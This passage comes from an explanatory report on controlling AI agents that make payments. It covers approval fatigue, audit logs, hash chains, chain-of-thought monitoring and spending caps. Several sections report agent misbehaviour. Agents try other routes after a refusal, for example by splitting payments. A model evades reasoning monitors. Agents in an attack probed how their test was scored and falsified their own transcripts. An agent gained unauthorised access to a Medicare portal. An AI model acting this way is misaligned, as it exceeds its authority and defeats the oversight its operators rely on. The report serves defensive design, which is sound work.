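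Delegation creates the same problem if the dispute agent hands the approved payment to a second agent and both try to make it. The ledger handles this by reserving part of the first agent's budget for the second. If the budget allows one payment, only one of the agents can make it.

A *rollback*, in which the harness returns the agent to an earlier saved state after an error, can also make a used-up approval valid again. If the saved state includes the count of the approval's uses, that count goes back to zero. Shah and Kathrotia therefore store approvals and their counts separately from everything that a rollback restores.

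A refusal also needs to cover later attempts to get the same result. Agents are designed to look for another route after a person denies a request, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions. If Weber refuses a payment of 400 euros, the agent might propose two payments of 200, which an exact match would treat as new actions. However, agents work better when they learn why a request failed. On 100 attacked tasks, structured feedback raised the number that agents completed safely from 9 to 37, and planning around the stated reason raised it to 55. Millstone and colleagues withhold the reason because an attacker could learn from it too, so the firm has to decide for each tool whether helping the agent matters more than keeping the reason from attackers.

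### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though it earlier gave the figure as 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

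The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is based on comparing different people at different points. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still miss more than half.

People did better in a study that gave them fewer requests in plainer words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

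A second group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The rules also did not reliably save time once the time to set them was included. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the other group. People who had set rules may have felt that the system was already protecting them, but Yan added extra participants to the rules group later, so the groups may have differed from the start.

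Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's participants saw seven bad actions among 18, while Anthropic's testers saw one among possibly dozens. Yan also described each action in everyday language, whereas a command often doesn't show what it will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stating in each request whether the user can undo the action, but warns that more information does not always make oversight easier.

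Many users change their settings to reduce approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking, and 62% had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. In Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. With experience, that share rose to over 40%, while interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns, according to the summary *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*.

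Experienced users therefore seem to watch the agent and step in when needed, instead of approving each action. Some of their confidence may be justified. Anthropic found that in its internal use, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session over five months, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But watching does little to prevent a harmful bank transfer, which may be complete before anyone reads about it.

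A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests, because a command that cannot affect anything outside it needs no approval. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the agent's work can stay inside the sandbox. The dispute agent could read and draft there, but it would still have to request approval for every supplier payment. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability and any need for network access breaks the isolation.

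### How attention runs out

An invented example shows how extra requests weaken approval. Suppose Weber has 20 minutes a day for approvals and a proper check takes two minutes. She checks ten requests properly and clicks through the rest. A proper check catches a harmful request 90% of the time, and a quick click catches it 5% of the time. If one of the day's *N* requests is harmful and it could be any of them, then for *N* of at least 10 her chance of catching it is

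*P*(*N*) = 0.9 × 10/*N* + 0.05 × (1 − 10/*N*)

| Requests in a day | Chance of catching the harmful one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 48% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 9% |

Weber is equally competent in every row. The extra requests use up her time, so each harmless one makes her less likely to spend her two minutes on the harmful one.

Suppose a fixed rule sends ten of 100 requests to Weber as high-impact and lets the other 90 run without review. If the rule selects the harmful request 80% of the time, her chance of catching it is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Reviewing all 100 would work better only if the rule missed the harmful request more than about 85% of the time. In this example, even a crude list of high-impact actions protects better than requiring approval for everything.

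### Accountability and blame

Defenders of approval want a named person to answer for any action with serious consequences. The *Singapore Consensus* finds that major agent platforms have adopted the same basic design, in which an agent pauses before such an action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. The case for approval is strongest for irreversible actions. The person approving may also know something that no record contains, such as a phone call in which a supplier dropped a claim. Anthropic has doubts about constant prompts but still calls approval of each action "an important backstop".

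Critics reply that approval often assigns responsibility without giving the person a real chance to exercise it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that users must pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and likely to have side effects. In NIST's view, clicking "allow" out of habit undermines the accountability approval was meant to provide. AWS writes that reflexive approval shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail". The *Singapore Consensus* also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

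A firm can test whether the defenders or the critics are right about its own reviewers by planting a few wrong requests, with payment disabled, and counting how many Weber refuses. If she refuses nine in ten, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for what she approves. If she refuses one in seven, the rate in Anthropic's test, her approval shows only who clicked, and most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set her workload. The defenders have the better case when reviewers approve a few irreversible payments a day, and the critics when they approve hundreds of routine steps.

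### Widening autonomy one operation at a time

AWS proposes that a firm start by having a person decide on every high-consequence action, then loosen control over one type of operation at a time. For each request, the firm records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. If the three agree over a sustained period, the firm moves that type of operation from approval beforehand to review afterwards, and eventually lets the agent do it alone. If the results get worse, the firm goes back a step. Some limits stay in place regardless of the record because the possible harm is unacceptable.

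*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and are poor evidence of what a user will want in future. A reviewer who approves 97% of requests without reading them will agree with the agent 97% of the time, however good or bad the agent is. Decisions to give an agent more autonomy should therefore rest mainly on outcomes.

Suppose the office wants the dispute agent to pay shortfalls of up to 500 euros without approval, to accounts on file, when the warehouse count supports the claim. It would first need to know how many past payments of this kind were wrong, after allowing time for complaints and audits. Planted requests would show whether Weber was paying attention while she reviewed those payments. In a sample of cases, she could also decide before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it couldn't influence her decision.

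The number of cases needed depends on how much a mistake costs. In view four's example, one extra wrong payment cancelled the savings from 300 cases, so autonomy saves money only if it adds errors in fewer than about 0.33% of cases. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3/*n*, so the office would need about 900 cases in a row without an error that a clerk would have caught. It might have to restart the count after a change of model, prompt or tool.

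Even 900 honest claims provide little evidence of how the agent would handle a forged one. An attacker can submit small, genuine claims until the office stops checking, and then send a false one. Before each reduction in checking, the office should have testers try to trick the agent, and afterwards it should keep checking a random sample of payments. Two people should still approve every change to a supplier's bank account, however good the agent's record, since one wrong change can redirect every later payment to that supplier.

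## What must an audit log record, and can it be trusted?

If the office lets the dispute agent pay small shortfalls without approval, it depends on records to find incorrect payments. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log "their actions and intent" so that nobody can tamper with the records and others can verify them. Actions are fairly easy to record because they pass through the harness, but intent is harder because its most direct trace is text the model writes about itself.

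### What each entry should contain

The log for any agent needs to record who acted, on whose authority, what they did and with which arguments, which rule allowed or refused it, what happened, and when. The nightly script might leave this entry:

```
time:       12 Nov 2026, 02:03:17 UTC
actor:      nightly-script, code version 4.2
authority:  finance manager's approval of version 4.2
action:     create payment
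arguments:  supplier 2081, invoice 7801, 1,250.00 EUR, account on file
rule:       payments policy, version 31: allowed
result:     paid, bank receipt 99120
inputs:     invoice 7801 and order 5530, database copy of 02:00
```

An audit log should record which version of a rule allowed a call, because rules change. Malik and colleagues keep their access rules in files that store every past version, so an investigator can recover the rule as it stood at the time of the call. Each change to the rules also needs a reviewer's approval.

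An audit log must also record refused requests. The system at Microsoft detected and blocked 47 attempts to gain extra privileges, and its language-model agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set. A log of only completed actions would omit these warning signs.

For the script, the code version and inputs usually explain the payment. The dispute agent's entry needs more, because the choice depended on a model and on everything the model had read:

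```
time:          12 Nov 2026, 14:06:02 UTC
actor:         dispute-agent, harness version 2.8
authority:     anna.weber
action:        release payment
arguments:     supplier 2081, invoice 7734, 400.00 EUR, account on file
rule:          dispute policy, version 12: allowed
result:        paid, bank receipt 99207
model:         exact model version and settings
instructions:  firm's prompt, version 19; Weber's request 640
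text read:     email 5512 (supplier, untrusted)
               delivery note 55 (warehouse, trusted)
tool replies:  order lookup 8101; payment history 8102
approval:      number 310, anna.weber, 14:05, use 1 of 1
```

The log should keep the tool replies as the agent received them, since the same lookup may return something different a week later. It should also record the source of each text, so that an investigator can check whether a supplier's words could have influenced the payment. The approval has its own number and a count of its uses, so that one approval cannot appear to cover two payments. For a fixed workflow, the log needs the model version, prompt, input and output of each step that calls a model. The rest of the entry is the same as for a script.

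Many existing logs lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded agent runs through software that checks whether events follow rules about their order. The records rarely included approvals and never included times. Without this information, the software flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write the entries, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

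### Repeating a run

An engineer who wants to know why the script paid invoice 7801 can usually rerun it. She loads code version 4.2, restores the 02:00 copy of the database and connects a dummy payment service in place of the bank. The script then produces the same result, and she can step through the code to find the line responsible. She can also correct the line and check that the new version would not have made the payment.

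This works only if the log covers everything that affected the result. A script may read the clock, use a random number or get an exchange rate from an outside service, so the log has to record those values too. Timing between programs, which caused the AWS outage, is harder to reproduce.

A reasoning agent may act differently on a second run even if the engineer restores all the text it read. The model normally picks each token partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences on the provider's servers can change a token, and one changed token can lead to a different tool call. The provider may also have replaced the model since the original run.

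The engineer can still feed the model's recorded outputs back through the harness and policy engine. This reproduces the sequence of tool calls and can show whether a new rule would have stopped the payment, but it cannot explain why the model generated the payment call.

To investigate why a language-model agent took an action, an investigator can run the model many times from the same starting point, with and without one change. Suppose the agent releases a payment in 46 of 50 runs when an email contains a certain hidden line, and in 1 of 50 without it. The line probably caused the original payment, though that run could have been one of the exceptions. The test requires the complete text the model received and access to the same model, so a firm should find out how long its provider will keep that model available.

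Shah and Kathrotia describe a system for diagnosing software faults that splits each diagnosis into four logged stages. Shorter stages make it easier to find and correct a failure, and engineers can resume from the failed stage instead of repeating the whole run.

### Hash chains

An intruder who steals money through the payment service may try to change the log afterwards. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and a different text almost certainly gives a different fingerprint. In a chain, the hash of each entry covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

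*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*))

Here *e*(*i*) is entry number *i*, *h*(*i*) is its hash and *H* is the hash function. The firm keeps a copy of the latest hash where people and programs with access to the log cannot change it.

A toy version can be calculated by hand. Each entry is just a payment amount in euros, *h*(0) = 1, and *H* multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount and keeps the last three digits. The first payment is 400 euros, so the first hash is 7 × 1 + 400 = 407. The second payment is 250 euros, which gives 7 × 407 + 250 = 3,099, so the second hash is 099. An intruder later changes the second amount from 250 to 50 euros.

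| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Amount after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 407 | 400 | 407 |
| 2 | 250 | 099 | 50 | 899 |
| 3 | 900 | 593 | 900 | 193 |

If the intruder changes only the amount, an auditor recalculates the second hash as 899 and finds 099 in the log. A more careful intruder also replaces the second and third hashes. The log is then consistent with itself, but its final hash is 193, while the copy stored elsewhere is 593. The auditor knows that someone changed the log, though not what the original amount was.

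The intruder could easily defeat the toy function by adjusting the third amount until the chain ended in 593 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

The protection depends on where the copy is kept and how recent it is. If the firm copies the latest hash once an hour, an intruder can rewrite or delete up to an hour of recent entries without leaving a mismatch. Someone who controls both the log and the copy can rewrite everything. One design that Shah and Kathrotia cite can publish its hashes on a public ledger, outside the operator's control. In tests on artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries.

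A chain also can't reveal events that were never recorded in it. If the dispute agent makes a payment using a bank key from a settings file, the log gets no entry and the chain remains valid. The office can find the omission only by comparing the log with a record from elsewhere, such as the bank statement. Every payment on the statement should have one entry in the log, and every completed payment in the log should appear on the statement. This comparison works equally well for the script.

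A chain also cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the harness records "account on file" without checking, and there is no account on file, the chain preserves the false entry.

### Recording what passes between steps

Even a complete list of tool calls can leave out the cause of a failure. In the memory-poisoning example, the dispute agent copied supplier 2081's supposed new bank account from an email into a note in March, then used the note in June. The log for June would contain the payment request but not the email that the account came from.

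In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia of Google proposed that the harness make a record each time information passes from one place to another. They identify eight such transfers. Four happen when an agent reads something from outside, writes to its memory, acts on the outside world, or hands a task to another agent. Three happen when the harness assembles a prompt, shortens a long history, or restores an earlier state after an error. The eighth happens when software later merges old memories.

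Information can go wrong at these points in several ways. A harmful text can enter unchecked, as the March email did. A summary can drop something important. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, software that shortened agents' histories kept on average only 17% of the users' restrictions. Merging memories can remove a warning about where a claim came from, which happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of model and memory system. A restored agent can keep traces of the work it was supposed to forget.

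Each record in the proposal lists what went into the transfer and what came out, with a hash and a label for each item's source and sensitivity. It also holds the time, the responsible person, any approval and the result of each check. In the example, the records would form this trail:

1. In March, the agent reads email 5512, which the harness labels as untrusted.
2. The agent writes note 88, and the record names email 5512 as its source.
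3. In June, the harness loads note 88 into the prompt.
4. The agent requests a payment, and the record names note 88 among the inputs.

An investigator traces the payment back to the email. A policy engine can also use the trail before the payment goes out, much as CaMeL and FIDES use their labels.

Most of the checks need no language model. Software can compare hashes, for example, or confirm that a second agent received no more authority than the first. Checking whether a summary preserved the meaning of a restriction needs a model, and hostile text might deceive that model too.

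The simple checks take little time or storage. In Shah and Kathrotia's test program, a typical record took between 12 and 82 millionths of a second and about 524 bytes. A run with 1,000 transfers would produce roughly half a megabyte, plus the stored texts. An agent that works through a computer screen needs far more space, since 1,000 screenshots take hundreds of megabytes or more.

### OpenTelemetry

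A system that mixes scripts and agents needs records that can be linked across both. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, divides a task into *spans*, each of which records one step and its start and end times. All the spans of a task share an identifier, so an engineer can follow an invoice from the fixed workflow through the nightly script to the dispute agent.

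OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set common names for fields in spans that record agent runs, model calls and tool executions. These fields include the agent's name, the model requested, the model that generated the response, the tool and the number of tokens. Because prompts, tool arguments and results can contain sensitive data, the conventions make recording them optional. In late 2025, the conventions still had "development" status, so field names could change.

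OpenTelemetry was designed mainly to help engineers find faults and delays, and firms often keep only a sample of the spans to save storage, which is not enough for auditing payments. The standard also does not chain the records, although a firm can put the hash and the missing fields into ordinary spans, as Shah and Kathrotia suggest.

One study compared three ways of keeping records, using 240 artificial runs. Half of the runs included a deliberate fault, such as a hostile text with a false source or an approval that became valid again after an earlier state was restored.

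| Records | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields from OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full records of each transfer | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the links between inputs and outputs, the full records would have led to the right step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs. These links therefore seem the most useful addition for a firm that already uses OpenTelemetry.

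The comparison favours the proposal because Shah and Kathrotia introduced the faults that their records are meant to expose, while real agents will fail in ways that nobody planned. Shah and Kathrotia's method also assumes that the harness is sound, and they acknowledge that an attacker could steer an agent towards a route that produces no record or flood the log with events.

### A model's written reasoning as evidence

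Many models write out intermediate reasoning, or a *chain of thought*, before they answer or call a tool. It is disputed whether an investigator should believe this reasoning.

The case for keeping the agent's reasoning is that no other record comes as close to stating a purpose. If the dispute agent pays a false claim, the tool calls look the same whether it misread the delivery note, followed a hidden instruction or ignored a limit it knew about. The reasoning may show which of these happened, and each needs a different remedy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper, with several OpenAI researchers among its authors, that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents. OpenAI has also said that monitoring the chain of thought helped researchers reduce unwanted behaviour.

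Critics answer that the text is another output of the model and may leave out what influenced the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, used a hint to reach its answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Some providers also give customers only a summary, so a firm may not have the full text.

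OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and other tests suggest that it breaks security limits less often than Sol. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

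A small calculation shows why this matters for an audit. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone reads the reasoning, that the agent knowingly broke a limit. Let *s* be the share of such cases in which the reasoning reveals it. If agents that did nothing wrong never write anything incriminating, the chance after an auditor finds nothing suspicious is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

With *p* at 10%, innocent-looking reasoning lowers the chance to about 1% if *s* is 90%, but only to about 5% if *s* is 50%. Such reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of innocence when it comes from a model that reveals less. An explicit statement that the agent knew about a limit and chose to ignore it remains strong evidence, because a model has little reason to invent such a statement.

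Auditors can also test written reasoning against the rest of the log. If the dispute agent wrote that the delivery note confirmed the shortfall, the list of texts it read should include that note. If it doesn't, the stated reason is false or at least incomplete. Reasoning therefore belongs in the log as a lead for the investigator to check, but should never serve as proof that an action was authorised.

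### What records established about the Hugging Face attack

The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had unusually full records, including the agents' raw reasoning. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had over 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs.

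METR matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them to establish how many agents had communicated, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and how many of those had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Those motives would have been hard to tell apart from a list of actions alone. Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task.

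The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated those times and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity. METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors and, from that sample, estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel.

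METR found that some of the agents had tried to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, the recorded command differed in places from the command that ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. It found no agent that had succeeded in changing older records, but could not rule it out. A hash chain would have helped detect changes to older records, but it would have preserved the falsified commands as the agents presented them. To catch those, an investigator needs a second record from a part of the system the agent cannot influence.

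Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewing agents missed data, reported differences that did not exist, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that they lied but could not rule it out. Hostile text in a log can also mislead a model that reads it. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, attackers planted false entries in a computer system's records and so caused the AI agents that maintained the system to act against it.

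Investigators cannot answer some questions about an incident from a log alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigation should answer, including whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether its training caused the behaviour. Investigators need to run the model again to answer the first question. METR could not run the main model involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers. Containing a dangerous model and preserving it as evidence therefore need separate arrangements.

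### Twelve weeks between access and notice

The Medicare case in Australia concerns records that existed for weeks before anyone found the relevant ones. An internal OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, gained unauthorised access to files in a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

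| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |

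OpenAI discovered the access by reviewing billions of agent test and training runs. It had evidently kept the records it needed, but no alarm had led it to warn the agency in June. After the discovery, OpenAI chose to wait four weeks before telling the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned to inform those affected even when its information is incomplete.

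The agency did not detect the access either. Kwon agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it.

Searching logs afterwards is expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified over 100 organisations of incidents. The invoice office has far less to read, but it must also choose between searching old logs and raising an alarm at the time. It could alert a person whenever an agent contacts an unfamiliar system, tries another route after a refusal, or makes a payment that has no matching log entry. For the script, any unfamiliar destination is suspicious. The dispute agent's routes vary more, so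 the same alarm will interrupt staff more often.

### Legal duties and privacy

The European Union's AI Act requires logs mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

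These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act states the purpose of the logs but, for most systems, does not list the fields they must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must record the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. A firm could probably satisfy the general duty without a hash chain or a record of every text an agent read.

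The nightly script falls outside the Act if people alone defined its rules. The dispute agent is an AI system, but settling invoices between companies is probably not a high-risk use. The office still has to keep payment records for years under tax and accounting law, whichever agent made the payment.

However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a firm keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs the data. People can also ask the firm to erase their data, though it may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data. A full log of the dispute agent contains suppliers' names, telephone numbers and emails, and shows how quickly Anna Weber reads each request. The script's log holds much less personal data, because the script reads a few fields instead of whole conversations.

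A firm can reduce the conflict by storing texts separately from the chain. The log entry holds only a hash of the email, and the email is kept in an encrypted store that few people can open. If the office deletes the email, the chain still verifies. An investigator can then check whether a copy from the supplier matches the deleted email, but cannot recover the text from the hash.

Ordinary hashes give little protection to short values such as telephone numbers, because someone who obtains the log could hash every possible number and look for a match. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest *keyed* hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. Auditors need to see screenshots, so instead of hashing them, the firm can store only the relevant part of the screen or black out personal details first. Under the GDPR, data that a firm can still link to a person with a key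 generally remain personal data, so these measures reduce the risk but don't end the firm's duties.

The hardest part to settle is how long to keep the texts. Shah and Kathrotia want the source of a memory kept for as long as the agent can use that memory, because otherwise an investigator could not trace the June payment to the March email. If the agent's notes never expire, this could mean keeping suppliers' emails indefinitely. If each note has an expiry date, the office can delete the note and its source together once any investigation or legal retention period has ended.

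## Which spending limits suit which agents?

An audit log helps the office find a wrong payment afterwards, while a spending cap limits how much an agent can lose before anyone checks the log. How well a cap works depends on when the cost becomes known.

A payment service can check the size of a supplier payment before any money leaves and refuse one that is too large. Charges for computing and model use are harder to check in advance. Model providers charge by the token, and nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model finishes. The cost of a trade can keep changing after the order goes through. A firm that buys shares for 10,000 euros can lose all of it, and one that sells borrowed shares can lose more than it received, because it must later buy them back at the market price. A trading limit therefore has to count the firm's holdings, obligations and pending orders as well as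 its spending.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty script cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

The script was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It had once included a function called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag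 that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that flag started Power Peg on the eighth server.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. While looking for the fault, its staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg there too.

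Knight had limits, but they could not stop these orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit could have halted the trading almost immediately. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders still waiting at the exchanges. The main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Before the market opened, another system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

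Enforced limits were already a legal duty. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), a broker needs controls reasonably designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if the order

- would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital threshold set in advance,
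- exceeds appropriate limits on price or size, alone or together with other orders over a short period, or
- appears to duplicate another order.

The broker must directly control these financial limits and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. That March, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

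FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body on a rule still in force, recommends "hard" blocks on bond orders that would breach a threshold. It also recommends a documented procedure for approving temporary increases and then restoring the original limit. Any firm that raises an agent's cap for a busy week needs the same procedure.

Knight's router had no language model and followed its code exactly. Scripts therefore need spending limits that software enforces before money moves, even at firms that run no language-model agents.

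### Limits for both kinds of agent

The invoice office can use the same five controls for the nightly script and the dispute agent, with different settings. The figures here are invented.

| Control | Nightly script | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per transaction | 5,000 euros | 500 euros |
| Cap per period | 60,000 euros a night | 1,500 euros a day |
| Rate limit | 200 payments a night | 5 payments an hour |
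| Approved payees | Any supplier on file | Only the supplier in the open case |
| Automatic stop | Total paid exceeds total of matched invoices | Two refused payments in one case |

A *cap per transaction* stops a single large mistake but not many small ones, and an agent can get round it by splitting a payment of 900 euros into two of 450. A *cap per period* blocks split payments once they would take the period's total over the limit. But if the period is a calendar day, an agent can spend the full cap just before midnight and again just after, so a daily cap of 1,500 euros allows 3,000 within minutes. The firm can prevent this by applying the cap to spending over the last 24 hours instead.

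A *rate limit* restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time, which gives people a chance to notice a fault. A list of *approved payees* limits where the money can go. The script needs the whole list because it pays every supplier, while the dispute agent needs only one payee at a time.

An *automatic stop* halts the agent when a measurement goes outside its expected range, and a person has to restart it. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Such a comparison is easy for the nightly script, which should never pay out more than the total of the invoices it matched, but harder for the dispute agent because a day's disputes have no correct total. The dispute agent's stop could instead respond to a run of refused payments, a cruder signal that may show the agent is looking for a way round a rule.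 For both agents, the stop should run in a separate program, since a fault in the agent could disable a stop inside it.

A firm can choose a period cap by working backwards from the loss it could accept. If an agent can spend at most *C* a day and someone reviews its payments every *d* days, the most it can lose before a review is

loss ≤ *C* × *d*

With a daily cap of 1,500 euros and a weekly review, the firm could lose up to 10,500 euros through the dispute agent between reviews. If the firm could accept a loss of only 3,000 euros, it could review every two days or lower the daily cap to about 430 euros. This calculation holds only if every payment is subject to the cap. It does not apply to trades, which can lose money after the agent has stopped.

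### Simultaneous requests and reservation

A cap can fail when several agents share a budget. Suppose three agents share 1,000 euros a day and have spent 400 when each requests a payment of 300 euros at the same moment. For each request, the payment service looks up the 400 euros already spent, adds 300 and allows the payment because 700 is within the budget. The total reaches 1,300 euros, although each check was correct for the figures it used.

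The remedy is to set money aside as soon as the service allows a payment. The service allows an amount *a* only if

spent + reserved + *a* ≤ budget

and adds *a* to the reserved total in the same step. The check and the reservation must form a single database operation that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise two requests could both pass the check before either reserved its money, which would be the same kind of race condition as in the AWS outage.

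| Request | Spent | Reserved before | Sum to check | Result | Reserved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, 300 euros | 400 | 0 | 700 | Allowed | 300 |
| Agent B, 300 euros | 400 | 300 | 1,000 | Allowed | 600 |
| Agent C, 300 euros | 400 | 600 | 1,300 | Refused | 600 |

When the bank confirms A's payment, the service moves 300 euros from reserved to spent. If the bank rejects B's payment, the service releases that reservation, and C can try again because 700 spent + 0 reserved + 300 requested = 1,000 euros.

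If a reply from the bank goes missing, the service should keep the reservation until the payment's status is confirmed. Releasing it after a timeout could let an agent spend money that the bank has already paid out. Keeping it reduces availability somewhat, because a stuck reservation can block valid payments until someone clears it.

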